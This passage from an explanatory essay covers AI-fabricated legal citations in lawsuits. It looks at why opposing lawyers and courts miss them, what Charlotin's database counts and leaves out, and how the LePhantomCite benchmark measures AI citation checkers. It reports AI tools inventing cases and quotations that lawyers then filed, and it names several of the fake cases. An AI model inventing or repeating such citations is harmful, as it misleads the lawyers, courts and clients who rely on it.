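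Each side had an out-of-state lawyer who wrote the briefs and a local lawyer who signed them. Kathryn Williams, for the City, used research software designed for the states where her firm usually practised, which did not include Mississippi. Her firm required lawyers to verify the software's results, but she did not check them. Kathleen Wilson, for Withers, used a drafting program called First Drafts. She said she had not known that AI could invent cases, but Aycock did not believe her. Two months after apologizing at the hearing, Wilson filed more nonexistent cases in a Louisiana bankruptcy court.

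The local lawyers, Shauncey Ridgeway and Mark McClinton, had not checked the citations, and McClinton had let Williams add his signature to documents he had not read. After the order arrived, Ridgeway had every citation in Withers's filings reviewed. The review found a fake quotation and a second filing that cited one of the fake cases, neither of which the City's lawyers or the court had listed. A lawyer on Withers's own side, with a definite reason to be suspicious and a review of every citation, found more in the filings than his opponent had.

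Aycock removed all four lawyers from the case, fined them $8,000 in total and barred Williams and Wilson from appearing in the district for two years. She had already cancelled the trial set for March. The City had to find new lawyers, and Withers had to do the same or continue without one.

### Why opponents miss fake cases

The owners in Noland most likely missed the fake cases because they expected to win anyway. Noland mainly argued that the law barred the owners from asking twice for judgment without a trial. The California Supreme Court had ruled in 2005 that a trial court may reconsider such a request, and the appeals court treated that decision as settling the point. The owners could win by citing it, whatever the other cases Noland cited contained.

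An opponent who is already likely to win gains little from exposing a fabrication. Suppose winning is worth $200,000 and exposure would raise the chance of winning from 95% to 99%. Exposure is then worth $8,000, so a search with a one-in-ten chance of finding a fabrication has an expected value of $800, which doesn't justify a cost of $1,500. If exposure would instead raise the chance of winning from 50% to 90%, the same search has an expected value of $8,000. An opponent is therefore most likely to overlook fabrications in weak briefs. This may have little effect on the outcome of the lawsuit, but the false quotations stay in the record, where someone else may copy them.

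Habit is another cause. LawNext points out that until a few years ago, lawyers could fairly safely assume that a case their opponent cited existed, even if they questioned what it meant or whether the quotation was in context. In the ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on 'non-offending counsel' for AI missteps*, Thomas Wilkinson, a Philadelphia lawyer on the American Bar Association's ethics committee, says lawyers may have double-checked an opponent's citations only when they seemed off or when the point was not routine. That works badly against AI models, which produce fake citations in the ordinary format and attach them to unremarkable statements of law. Williams, for example, maintained that the legal points her fake cases supported were correct, and a reader who agreed with those points would have had no reason to look up the cases.

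Somebody also has to pay for the time checking takes. At the ten minutes per citation assumed in the simple model, checking the 23 quotations in Mostafavi's opening brief would have taken nearly four hours. Garner, in *Bryan Garner on the discipline of getting caught*, writes that many lawyers used to skip checking even their own citations because it didn't seem worth it. Checking an opponent's citations costs just as much, and the client may get nothing for it.

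An opposing lawyer may save time by reading only the part of a brief that concerns their client. In Landberg v. City of New York, a woman who had tripped on a loose brick sued both a landowner and the city. Her appeal brief cited at least three cases that appeared to be fictitious and misrepresented ten others. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* recounts that the appeals court found the problem while preparing for the hearing and asked both defendants' lawyers why they had not raised it. The city's lawyer answered that she had read the brief but concentrated on the part about the city. When there are several defendants, each lawyer can reasonably do this, and some pages may go unchecked.

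Lawyers also rely on one another. McClinton trusted Williams, Ridgeway trusted Wilson, and Bonar trusted the trial court's record. Torres Campos comes close to complete dependence, the worst case in the simple model of detection. Each new document made *Twigg* look more reliable, although nobody had added evidence for it. By the end, Bonar thought she had to defend the citations because they were in the court's order.

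These cases don't show that AI models caused both sides to make the same mistake. In Withers, the two sides used different programs and cited different fake cases, and a search in an ordinary legal database would have exposed any of them. The lawyers shared a habit of not checking citations rather than a false belief. They also can't have had a tacit agreement to overlook each other's fake cases, because neither side knew that its own briefs contained any.

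Noland comes closer to a shared failure of AI models, though only on one side of the lawsuit. Daily Journal's *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction* reports that Mostafavi used ChatGPT to improve his brief and then ran the result through Claude, Gemini and Grok. All 21 false quotations still reached the court. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes several models will catch one another's fabrications. But it is not clear whether Mostafavi told the models to open each case and compare the wording, which is a different task from looking over a brief.

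AI may also have supplied the false details that made *Twigg*, a fabrication from a human source, look like a real case. The Reddit article did not include the extra citations and date that Bonar gave the appeals court. She could not remember where they came from and conceded that she might have got them from AI tools.

### Errors in the court's own rulings

The court, rather than the opponent, found the fakes in Noland, Withers and Landberg, so it might seem to be a diligent neutral checker. Some courts do work that way. Garner describes how clerks for Guido Calabresi, a federal appeals judge in New York, begin with the citations in every brief. They check whether each quotation is accurate and whether the case supports the point, and Calabresi reads the arguments only afterward. This check doesn't depend on the opponent's suspicions or on how close the case is.

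Many courts have no time to check citations. Marina Garcia Marmolejo, a federal judge in Laredo, Texas, sanctioned a lawyer whose brief cited only one real case, which the opposing lawyer had supplied. She wrote that her busy court had "scant resources to spare" for finding false citations, Bloomberg Government reported. The commissioner in Torres Campos, a dog-custody dispute, signed a lawyer's draft order without checking the citations.

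Judges have also issued rulings with AI errors of their own. In 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, called out two federal judges, Julien Neals of New Jersey and Henry Wingate of Mississippi, for publishing faulty rulings, according to Bloomberg Government. In letters Grassley released that October, Neals said an intern had used ChatGPT for research, and Wingate said a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity to help with drafting. Both rulings had been issued before the usual review.

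In both cases the losing side's lawyers pointed out the errors, and the judge withdrew the ruling. The loser has about as strong a motive as anyone in a lawsuit to find such errors, because an invented quotation in the ruling may be a way to overturn it. Here adversaries checked a neutral party, the reverse of what happened in Noland. Torres also found the false cases in the ruling against him once he had lost and needed a reason to appeal. He was too late because his lawyer had drafted that ruling and had not objected to the cases in the trial court.

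The four sets of facts are reasonably consistent with the idea that people check when they need the answer. The losing side needed to know whether a ruling was sound, and the appeals court in Noland needed to know whether the cases supported the arguments it had to decide. Yadegari already had a winning argument, so he didn't need to know either of these things. On this view, a neutral checker is reliable only if checking is part of the job, as it is for Calabresi's clerks.

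### Whether lawyers must check the other side's citations

Several judges have told lawyers that they should have checked their opponents' cases. In Nuvola v. Wright, a Minneapolis trial court found it "troubling" in November 2025 that a lawyer had not checked his opponent's nonexistent cases. The court reasoned that lawyers have to respond to each other's arguments, which includes a basic check of the cases behind them. It objected to being left as "the last line of defense". But it did not sanction the lawyer, because he had not cited any nonexistent cases himself.

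April Dawson, an associate dean at North Carolina Central University School of Law, has tracked such rulings since Noland. She told the ABA Journal that lawyers' duty to advocate zealously for their clients includes carefully reading the cases their opponents rely on. A lawyer who does so will notice when one of them does not exist. Because the duty is to the client, Dawson's argument is strongest where the fake case matters to the outcome. It is less convincing for a lawyer like Yadegari, who could win without the extra hours and whose client would have had to pay for them.

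Other judges have invoked a duty to the court. A federal court in Texas wrote in Elizondo v. City of Laredo that it expected all parties to alert it to false citations, because undetected errors could lead to a result the law did not support. At the Landberg hearing, Judge Valerie Brathwaite Nelson told the lawyers that anyone who had read the brief and looked at the cases would have realized they had to speak up. In Perez-Castillo v. Blanche, a federal appeals court in Chicago found that about half the cases in an immigration lawyer's brief either did not exist or were wrongly labelled as that court's decisions. The judges asked the government's lawyer whether the government should have noticed, and indicated that it could have been more diligent.

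Wilkinson objects to going further and punishing such lawyers. The federal rule on improper filings and the professional rule on honesty toward the court concern what a lawyer signs or tells the court. A lawyer whose own filings are accurate has broken neither, and Wilkinson calls sanctions there "somewhat of a slippery slope". He accepts that a court disappointed by a lawyer's lack of diligence may refuse a request for relief, and he thinks judges are raising the standard of competence.

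The practical disagreement is therefore fairly small. Dawson expects courts to keep calling out lawyers who did not check, and Wilkinson expects those lawyers to lose fees or other relief. No court in the cases described here fined a lawyer merely for missing the other side's fabrications. In Withers, Aycock sanctioned each lawyer for unverified citations in that lawyer's own filings. Torres suffered the heaviest consequence, but his lawyer had included the fake cases in a document of her own.

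The existing rules give limited support to a general duty to check an opponent's citations. Joe Stephens, a lawyer at the company Steno, argues for one in Bloomberg Government's *Detecting AI Misconduct by Opposing Counsel Is a Lawyer's Duty* (2025), but concedes that California's rules do not explicitly require it. He relies on a rule that lawyers must report another lawyer's dishonesty when they know of credible evidence for it. Taken alone, that rule slightly favours the lawyer who never looks, because it applies only to lawyers who already know, and one who finds a fake case has to act on it. The UIC Law Library also distinguishes reporting known misconduct from investigating every filing, although it ends by calling the review of an opponent's citations a professional obligation.

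Lichfield v. Kubler concerns the duty of the lawyer who files a brief, rather than the opponent's duty to check it. In July 2026 the 10th Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court based in Denver, considered whether a documentary series had defamed the operator of a school for troubled teenagers. One brief contained fabricated citations, and the lawyer responsible filed a correction the day after the judges asked about them at the hearing. Garner quotes the court's closing rebuke to that lawyer: "it should not have taken questioning at argument to elicit such a response". The court wanted the lawyer to correct such errors "explicitly and without prompting", and the passage Garner quotes does not criticize the other side for failing to notice them.

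Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, reports that the same court has since adopted a rule on verification. From the start of 2027, lawyers and people representing themselves must certify that a human has verified every authority and quotation they cite. If they break the rule, the court can disregard the affected argument, strike the document, decide the appeal against them or make them pay part of the opponent's fees. Checking adds the least work when the filer does it, because the filer should have read the cases already. But the rule relies on filers, who failed to verify their citations in all three lawsuits. Four lawyers had signed the briefs in Withers, and under the federal rules each signature already certified a reasonable inquiry into the law.

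A duty on opposing lawyers to look for fake cases would add a second check, but courts could not enforce it without doing some checking themselves. A judge learns that a lawyer overlooked a fake case only after someone else has found it, so a court that seldom checks will seldom catch lawyers who neglect the duty. In Noland, Perez-Castillo and Landberg, the court found the fake cases itself and had already spent the time it wished the opposing lawyers had spent.

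## What the records of caught fabrications can and cannot show

In some of the lawsuits described so far, an opponent found the invented cases, and in others only the court did. These lawsuits are not a random sample, so they cannot show which happens more often. Most attempts to count start from a public database that Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher at the business school HEC Paris, has run since 2025.

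### Charlotin's database

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which a court or tribunal discusses a party's use of AI more than in passing. The court must have found, or at least implied, that the party relied on material an AI model made up. An accusation from the other side is normally not enough, although Charlotin includes a few unconfirmed cases as a judgment call. He does not try to cover every fake citation.

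Many entries involve no punishment beyond a warning, and some involve no fabrication in the sense used here. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, reports that in 933 of 2,203 entries a party cited a real authority that does not support the party's claim.

The database has grown quickly. The first two totals below come from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), the third from Charlotin, and the last from Vaquill, a company that sells legal data.

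| Date | Entries | Average added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| June 9, 2025 | 149 | |
| December 16, 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| May 17, 2026 | 1,455 | 5.0 |
| October 10, 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

Of the 2,184 entries in October, 1,492 (68%) were American. The steady pace in 2026 doesn't prove that the problem has levelled off, because additions include older rulings and depend on how fast people can find and enter them. A New York Times report excerpted in Slashdot's *'AI Slop' in Court Filings* describes lawyers who help Charlotin by setting alerts for phrases such as "fabricated cases". A ruling that ignores a fake citation would not trigger these alerts.

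It is hard to tell how much of the growth comes from more fabrication and how much from better checking. eDiscovery Today doubts that better checking is the main cause, since people would then have found many more cases from 2023 and 2024. That argument is weak because courts seldom reopen the briefs in finished lawsuits, so better checking would mostly add new rulings and few from those years.

The American share is also high partly because American cases are easier to find. *GenAI, Fake Law & Fallout* (2025), by the UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession, counts 520 cases in ten countries, 319 of them American. The centre attributes the high American count partly to the number of courts and lawsuits, and partly to an online system that gives the public access to federal court filings. Many Australian courts, by contrast, publish only selected decisions.

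### Which lawyers get caught

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn used the database to see which American lawyers file this material. The analysis covers 114 cases decided between June 2023 and early October 2025 and excludes 160 in which people represented themselves. Pfefferkorn read the court orders to identify the lawyers responsible, then looked up the size of their firms.

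Of the 129 firms and government offices involved, 50.4% were lawyers practising alone and 39.5% were firms of two to 25 lawyers. The plaintiff's lawyers filed the material in 64 cases (56%) and the defendant's in 35 (31%). The other 15 cases, such as bankruptcies and family disputes, did not fit either label.

These figures describe only the lawyers who got caught. Pfefferkorn doesn't say what share of all filings small firms write, so the analysis can't show whether their filings are unusually likely to contain fakes. The difference between plaintiffs and defendants could also reflect how thoroughly the other side checked. A plaintiff's lawyer working alone may face a company represented by a larger firm that can afford to look up every case, while a defendant's lawyer may face an opponent with less time and fewer databases.

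Pfefferkorn included cases whether the opposing lawyers, the court or both had identified the errors, but did not count them separately.

### Who found the fabrication

Vaquill lists the database's columns, which include the court, the party responsible, the AI tool, the kind of error and the penalty. None records who noticed the error, and the published breakdowns omit this too. The law firm MBHB, in *AI Hallucination in Legal Cases Remain a Problem*, sorted 129 early entries by country, party, type of error and penalty. Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, counted American entries by year, party and penalty.

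Some entries do mention who noticed the fabrication, which allows a rough count. The table below covers two runs of entries from Charlotin's list, 17 for rulings dated April 25 to May 8, 2025, and 50 for rulings dated November 4 to 17. An opponent or a court counts as a finder only if the entry describes it searching for the cited material or raising the problem before the ruling. A court's order to explain the citations does not count, because the opponent may have complained first.

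| Who noticed, according to the entry | April–May | November | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Court | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Both | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Not stated or unclear | 11 | 48 | 59 |

The sample can't show which finder is more common. The finder is unknown in 88% of the entries, and deciding a few borderline cases differently among the rest would change the order.

Even when an entry doesn't mention the opponent, the opponent may have found the fabrication before the court did. The entry for Harris v. Take-Two, a lawsuit in Colorado, quotes only the court's warning of May 6, 2025. But *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) cites the defendant's filing of March 6 as its source for a false quotation in the same lawsuit, so the opponent had probably noticed it two months before the warning. A proper count would require reading the full set of filings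 in each lawsuit.

### Why a complete count would not settle the matter

Even if we knew who found each fabrication, the totals could make the worse detector look better. An opponent usually gets the first chance to object, because it has to answer a brief before the court rules. Once the opponent has reported a fabrication, the court can confirm it but can't be the first to find it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that briefs contain 100 fabrications and opponents find 50 of them. Courts would find 60 of the 100 if they checked alone, but they can be the first to find only the 50 that opponents missed. At the same 60% rate, they find 30 of those. A perfect list of first finders would therefore credit opponents with 50 and courts with 30, although courts are the better detectors. The list would also omit the 20 fabrications that nobody found.

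Other gaps make the record understate how often opponents catch fabrications. MacMull gave Feldman a day to withdraw his brief in Flycatcher, and if Feldman had done so, the fake cases might never have reached a ruling. The UNSW centre says its own count is incomplete partly because some errors are corrected early or resolved privately before a hearing. Court staff can also resolve problems quietly. But Charlotin's rule against including mere allegations affects only opponents, because their discoveries normally enter the database only if the court confirms them. The database doesn't show how far these opposing biases cancel out.

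Many of the cases also involve people without lawyers. By Vaquill's count, self-represented people filed the material in 885 of the 1,492 American entries (59%). The same was true of 82% of 138 Canadian decisions, according to National Magazine's *The missing defendant in Canada's fictitious case law crisis* (2026). For comparison, MBHB cites 27% for self-represented parties in American federal civil cases from 2000 to 2019, though the database Vaquill counted also covers state courts and agencies.

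A single detection rate for opponents would combine people with very different abilities to check citations, such as Avianca's lawyers and a business owner without a lawyer. A company facing a self-represented person often has a lawyer with access to a legal database, but a self-represented person facing a lawyer may have neither training nor access. In Simpson v. Hung Long Enterprises, a small dispute in British Columbia, the company's owner had no lawyer and tried to make sense of submissions that cited four invented cases. The tribunal called his legal research "an utter waste of his time" and awarded the company 500 Canadian dollars.

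Rulings often leave out the details needed to tell whether opponents and courts catch different kinds of fabrication. Macintosh Zheng (2026), in *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts*, searched public decisions for wording judges use when they can't verify a case, and found 111 that mentioned fictitious citations. In 54 of them, the court did not identify the citations.

### Courts that research the law themselves

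Comparing countries might seem to avoid these problems. German judges are expected to know and research the law themselves, whatever the lawyers cite, so a German court acts more like a neutral checker than most American courts do. If neutral checking works better, fewer fabrications should influence German rulings.

The available records contain too little detail to test whether adversarial debate catches fabrication better than a single diligent checker. For example, in April 2025 the higher regional court in Celle dealt with a lawyer's filing that cited four nonexistent decisions. According to Charlotin's one-line entry, the court treated them as unverifiable citations and did not rely on them. The entry does not show who first noticed the problem, and it lists no penalty.

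The case suggests why a count of German rulings would be misleading. A judge who researches a question independently has little need for the lawyer's citations and can ignore a false one without writing about it. A low German total could therefore mean that lawyers there file few fabrications, or that judges routinely notice them but don't mention them in their rulings.

The difference between the two systems is also one of degree. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, quotes an American court that found nonexistent citations by the "old-fashioned process" of looking up and reading the lawyers' key cases, rather than by using Westlaw's tool for listing and checking the authorities in a brief. A court that works this way can miss a fake among the minor citations, as can an opponent who checks the most important ones first.

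### Estimating the fabrications that nobody caught

If opponents and courts search separately, Pólya's proofreading method can estimate how many fabrications both missed. When opponents find *n*₁, courts find *n*₂ and *m* of these are the same ones, the estimated total is

*N* = (*n*₁ × *n*₂) / *m*

The fabrications found by the court can be used to estimate what share of all fabrications the opponents caught. If the opponents caught 60% of the court's finds, and those finds are typical, they probably caught about 60% of all fabrications. Dividing the total number they caught by 60% gives the estimate for *N*.

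Suppose, using invented numbers, that opponents find 60 fabrications and courts find 40, including 24 that opponents also found. The estimated total is 60 × 40 / 24 = 100. Together they have found 76 different fabrications, so about 24 remain undetected. The overlap also gives each side's detection rate, which a list of first finders cannot provide. Opponents found 24 of the 40 that courts found (60%), and courts found 24 of the 60 that opponents found (40%).

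Now suppose the opponents tell the court about all 60. The court confirms each one and finds 16 of the other 40 by itself, the same 40% rate as before. Its total is now 76, and the overlap is 60.

| | Separate searches | Opponents tell the court |
|---|---|---|
| Found by opponents | 60 | 60 |
| Found or confirmed by courts | 40 | 76 |
| Overlap | 24 | 60 |
| Estimated total | 100 | 76 |
| Estimated number still uncaught | 24 | 0 |
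| True number still uncaught | 24 | 24 |

The estimate now equals the number already caught, as it always will when opponents report everything they find and the court confirms it. The court also appears to have a detection rate of 100%, because confirming a fabrication counts as finding it. If the record instead names only the first finder, the overlap is zero and the formula gives no answer.

Lawsuits normally work in one of these two ways, because an opponent's objection is useful only if the court hears it. To get a valid estimate, a court would need its clerks to check a brief before seeing the opponent's response, and to record what they found. Even then, the estimate would be too low, as it was for the proofreaders, if the clerks and the opponent tended to catch the same easy fakes.

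### A random audit of filings

A better study would draw briefs at random from everything filed in certain courts over a certain period, so that the sample included filings nobody had questioned as well as those somebody had. A neutral team with full database access would look up every citation and quotation without knowing whether anyone had objected. The team would then read the rest of each court file to see what the opponent and the court had noticed, and in what order.

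This would show how often filings contain fabrications, what share of them nobody catches, and how often opponents catch them. It would show the court's detection rate only for fabrications the opponent missed, which is not the rate the court would achieve if it always checked first. To measure that rate, some courts could have clerks check a random selection of briefs before any response arrived. Researchers would also have to exclude lawsuits that settled before the opponent's answer was due, since those opponents may never have had a reason to read the brief closely.

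The main obstacle is the time that checking takes. If one filing in 100 contained a fabrication, researchers would need about 10,000 filings to find 100 of them. With 100 fabrications, they could measure a detection rate near 50% to within about ten percentage points. At 20 citations per filing and ten minutes per citation, the checking would take about 33,000 hours, or more than 16 years of full-time work for one person. A program could do a first pass, but people would still have to check a random sample of the filings it cleared, or the results would leave out the fabrications it missed.

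Nobody seems to have published an audit of this kind. The closest work is a by-product of a test of automated checkers. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, describes an AI checker run on excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had chatbots. The checker found more than ten errors that the briefs' writers had missed. One brief gave volume 216 for a case printed in volume 276, and another quoted "jurisdiction over" where the source has "jurisdiction of".

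The checker found these errors as an audit would, in ordinary briefs that the researchers had not picked for suspected mistakes. But the errors were slips in references to real sources, not fabrications, and the researchers do not report whether the opposing lawyers or the judges noticed them at the time.

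## An AI citation checker working alone: the LePhantomCite test

Liu and colleagues found those slips while testing whether an AI model could check citations as a law clerk does. They planted errors in real briefs, so they could count the ones the checker missed. Their test, LePhantomCite (short for "legal phantom citation"), has no opposing side and is probably the closest anyone has come to measuring a diligent neutral checker.

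### Five kinds of citation error

An American case citation has several parts, and each can be wrong separately. "*Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767" refers to a decision that begins on page 762 of volume 997 of the Federal Reporter, a printed series of appeals court rulings, and to the relevant passage on page 767. A brief usually accompanies the citation with a quotation from the decision or a statement of what the court decided. Liu and colleagues sorted the errors they found in real filings into five kinds.

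| Kind of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Nonexistent case | A plaintiff without a lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which matches no real case |
| Mismatched name | A lawyer cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* with a Westlaw number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob* |
| Misquotation | The plaintiff in Harris v. Take-Two quoted a Supreme Court phrase about courts' power "to police themselves" that is not in the cited decision |
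| Misrepresented case | A lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin*, a real case, for a rule about defamation that it does not contain |
| Wrong page | The researchers changed a reference to page 514 of a decision to page 511 |

Nonexistent cases, mismatched names and misquotations are fabricated citations. A checker would see *Varghese* as a mismatched name, because its citation leads to a different decision. A wrong page number is usually a slip, and whether a case has been misrepresented is often debatable.

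The test consists of 1,300 short excerpts. A thousand come from 245 federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, and the researchers planted errors in half of these excerpts. They replaced some citations with references to law reports that do not exist, such as "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183", and gave other cases the wrong name or number. They made these changes throughout a brief so that a checker could not spot them by comparing one page with another. They also changed page references to point to an earlier page of the same decision. An AI model replaced one or two words in some quotations with synonyms and rewrote some statements of law to make them false, such as by reversing who has the burden of proof.

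The remaining 300 excerpts are summaries of real cases, written by AI models for an earlier study. The researchers compared each with Westlaw and found that 258 were wrong. Altogether, 1,107 of the test's 4,499 citations, or about one in four, contain an error.

### How the checker works

The checker is an AI model with access to search tools. It first lists every citation, quotation and statement of law in the excerpt and marks each as pending. It then chooses the search that should reduce its uncertainty most. It usually starts by looking up the volume and page in CourtListener, a free database of court opinions. If it finds a case there, it compares its name with the one cited, downloads the opinion and searches it for the quoted words. To check a statement of law, it has to read the relevant part of the opinion.

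If the lookup fails, the model searches CourtListener by name, then the web. After each step it updates its list, marking each item correct, false or pending. It can take up to 30 steps before it must report the passages it considers false. GPT-5, the most thorough model in this setup, averaged 15.3 steps per excerpt, although half the excerpts contained no more than two citations.

In one run, CourtListener had no record of *Walters v. Benedict College*, an unpublished decision that the brief cited by its Westlaw number. GPT-5 searched the web, found a document from another federal court that cited the case by the same number, and correctly accepted the case as genuine. But a checker that accepts one document's citation as confirmation of another's could make the same mistake as Bonar in a case like Torres Campos, where an official order repeated a citation to the nonexistent *Twigg*.

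### What GPT-5 found and missed

On the 390 excerpts reserved for the final test, GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors when it could search and 58.2% when it could not. The published percentages imply that it found 265 of 314 errors with search.

| Kind of error | Errors in the final test | Found by GPT-5 with search | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent case | 31 | 31 | 100% |
| Mismatched name | 57 | 57 | 100% |
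| Misquotation | 42 | 40 | 95.2% |
| Misrepresented case | 131 | 109 | 83.2% |
| Wrong page | 53 | 28 | 52.8% |

GPT-5 therefore caught 128 of the 130 fabricated citations, or 98%, with nobody arguing against the brief. If it did as well on Noland's opening brief, it would find 20 of the 21 false quotations, none of which the opposing lawyer reported.

Liu and colleagues give no breakdown by kind for GPT-5 without search, but the drop in overall recall shows how much the records matter. In *LegalCiteBench*, Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) asked 21 models to supply or complete case citations from memory, and even the strongest scored below 7 out of 100. Recognizing a false citation is easier than supplying the right one, but a model without records has little to compare the citation with. Schwartz relied on this kind of checker when he asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real.

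GPT-5's perfect score on nonexistent cases probably overstates how well it would do on real briefs. The planted cases cited series of law reports that do not exist, whereas a chatbot is more likely to invent a plausible number in a real series. The mismatched case names partly make up for this, because they were paired with real numbers. But none of the nonexistent cases had a believable Westlaw number. Fakes that do may be the hardest to detect, since many genuine cases with Westlaw numbers are missing from free databases. The misquotations were probably harder to catch than most in real briefs, because a changed word or two is easier to miss than an invented sentence.

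Many of the 49 misses had little to do with legal difficulty. In 18, GPT-5 ran out of steps before it had checked the citation. Another 15 were reliability failures, such as stopping early or returning an answer in the wrong format. In almost 40% of excerpts, it looked up the same citation more than once, often after a search had already found nothing. These problems would probably be worse in full briefs, the longest of which ran to 193 pages and more than 1,000 citations.

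### False alarms

Liu and colleagues combine recall with precision, the share of flags that are right, in a score called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 gives both equal weight and is low if either is low. With search, GPT-5 had an F1 of 55.0%. Since its recall was 84.4%, the formula can be rearranged to give its precision:

precision = F1 × recall / (2 × recall − F1) = 0.550 × 0.844 / (1.688 − 0.550) ≈ 0.41

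Search raised precision only from 36.9% to 40.8%, a much smaller gain than it brought in recall. Even with search, about 59 of every 100 flags were false alarms.

Precision would be even lower in ordinary filings, which contain a smaller share of errors than the test does. Liu and colleagues measured more realistic error rates by giving eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for legal documents. The requests were modelled on filings known to contain AI errors. The best model, a 2024 version of GPT-4o, invented or mismatched 1.23% of its citations, compared with 6.57% for the later GPT-5.1.

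GPT-5's results imply roughly 40 false flags for every 100 sound citations in the test. The figure is approximate because one citation can produce several flags, such as one for its page and another for its quotation. The table below shows the results GPT-5 would produce for 1,000 citations if its recall and rate of false flags stayed the same. It also includes Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programming and other computer tasks, which the researchers ran with the newer Opus 4.8 model. Claude Code had a recall of 62.8% and a precision of 76.1%.

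| Share of citations with errors | Checker | Errors found | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24.6%, as in the test | GPT-5 | 208 | 301 | 41% |
| | Claude Code | 155 | 49 | 76% |
| 6.57%, as for GPT-5.1 | GPT-5 | 55 | 373 | 13% |
| | Claude Code | 41 | 60 | 41% |
| 1.23%, as for GPT-4o | GPT-5 | 10 | 395 | 3% |
| | Claude Code | 8 | 64 | 11% |

These rates are for documents that AI models wrote, and fabrications should be rarer across all filings. In a brief with 30 citations and no fabrications, GPT-5 would raise about 12 false alarms and Claude Code about two. If each citation takes ten minutes to check, a person would need two hours to dismiss GPT-5's false alarms and 20 minutes to dismiss Claude Code's, compared with five hours to check all 30 citations.

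Claude Code had the best overall F1 in the study, 68.8%, but GPT-5 was better at finding fabrications. Claude Code found 93.5% of nonexistent cases, 83.8% of mismatched names and 71.7% of misquotations. A court that wanted to miss as few fabrications as possible might prefer GPT-5 despite the extra work, while an opponent paying by the hour might prefer Claude Code.

Either tool would make checking citations much less work for both an opponent and the court. As checking gets easier, an opponent's stronger motive becomes less of an advantage in finding invented cases, because even someone with little to gain can spare the effort.

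### Whether the case supports the point

A lookup can settle whether a cited case exists, and text matching, which quote checkers use in some AI debates, can settle whether the case contains the quoted words. Neither shows whether the case supports the lawyer's argument. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, matches each kind of mistake to a way of catching it. A free lookup catches a fake citation. Spotting a misstated case requires a careful reading, and spotting an overturned one requires a citator, a service that tracks how later rulings treated a case. Catching a weak argument requires a lawyer who knows the client and the case.

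Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, tested careful reading separately from searching. They gave seven models the full text of a decision by New York's highest court and a short statement about it, of the kind lawyers put in brackets after a citation. The models had to decide whether the decision supported the statement, contradicted it or did not address it. An AI model had written the 3,396 statements. It made some false, for example by reversing the outcome or attributing the majority's view to a dissenting judge. In others it added a precedent or a detail that the decision never mentions.

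The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 97% of the time. It may have had an advantage, because the researchers had used it to collect the real examples they based the test on. Across all seven models, 4.3% of statements that the decision contradicted were marked as supported, compared with 15.4% of statements that it did not address. The models did worst on added precedents, with an average accuracy of 72%. Even when given the whole decision, they often failed to detect that something was missing from it.

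Some of these apparent errors are debatable. One decision upheld a conviction under section 600(2)(a) of New York's traffic law. The accompanying statement described the crime as "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident", which is what that section prohibits. Demir and Canbaz counted the statement as unsupported because the decision never describes the crime, and at least six of the seven models got it wrong by that standard. Many lawyers would probably accept the statement, whereas there is no comparable disagreement over whether *Varghese* exists.

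Only eight statements were misjudged by all seven models, so Demir and Canbaz suggest that combining models could reduce errors. It probably would, but the models' mistakes overlap far more than chance would predict. If the errors were independent, the expected number of statements misjudged by all seven would be much less than one, given how often each model was wrong. Unclear statements and shared legal knowledge could both explain some of the overlap.

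The models rejected only 2.2% of supported statements, far below GPT-5's rate of false alarms in LePhantomCite. This suggests that many of GPT-5's false alarms came from problems finding and handling the documents rather than from misunderstanding them. But the comparison is rough, because an AI model wrote the supported statements to fit decisions it had just read, while practising lawyers describe cases more loosely.

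### Records behind paywalls

A failed search is weak evidence of fabrication if the database is incomplete. Liu and colleagues collected 27,949 different citations from their original briefs, and CourtListener had no match for about 10% of them (2,854). Most of those used numbers assigned by Westlaw or Lexis. The final test included 132 sound citations missing from CourtListener. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and cheaper model, wrongly flagged 65.9% of them, GPT-5 flagged 25.0% and Claude Code about 11%. Claude Code often found the opinion by searching for its contents instead, which can confirm that a case exists but not that its number is right.

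These missing records account for less than a tenth of GPT-5's false flags, so a checker could avoid most of the rest by looking only for nonexistent cases and mismatched names. If it found all of them and wrongly flagged only a quarter of the genuine citations missing from CourtListener, it would raise about 26 false alarms per 1,000 sound citations. Its precision would be 73% if 6.57% of citations were false, compared with 13% for GPT-5's full check, and 33% if 1.23% were false, compared with 3%. A complete database would remove most of the remaining false alarms.

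Missing page numbers are a separate problem. Official page numbers often come from commercial publishers, and about a fifth of the opinions the models retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. Liu and colleagues earlier reported that GPT-5 caught only 18.2% of wrong page numbers, and attributed this to a lack of access rather than to the model. The later version of the checker shows page breaks where the records include them, which may explain the rise to 52.8%.

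People face the same obstacle, since commercial services can charge as much as $100 per search. The Texas State Law Library's *Legal FAQs* directs residents to Fastcase, a legal database they can use with a free library account, and to Westlaw and Lexis at the library. Canada's free national database, CanLII, has nearly complete coverage of decisions since 2001, and one Canadian tribunal described checking a case as "a simple search on CanLII". But CanLII does not allow automated agents to search it.

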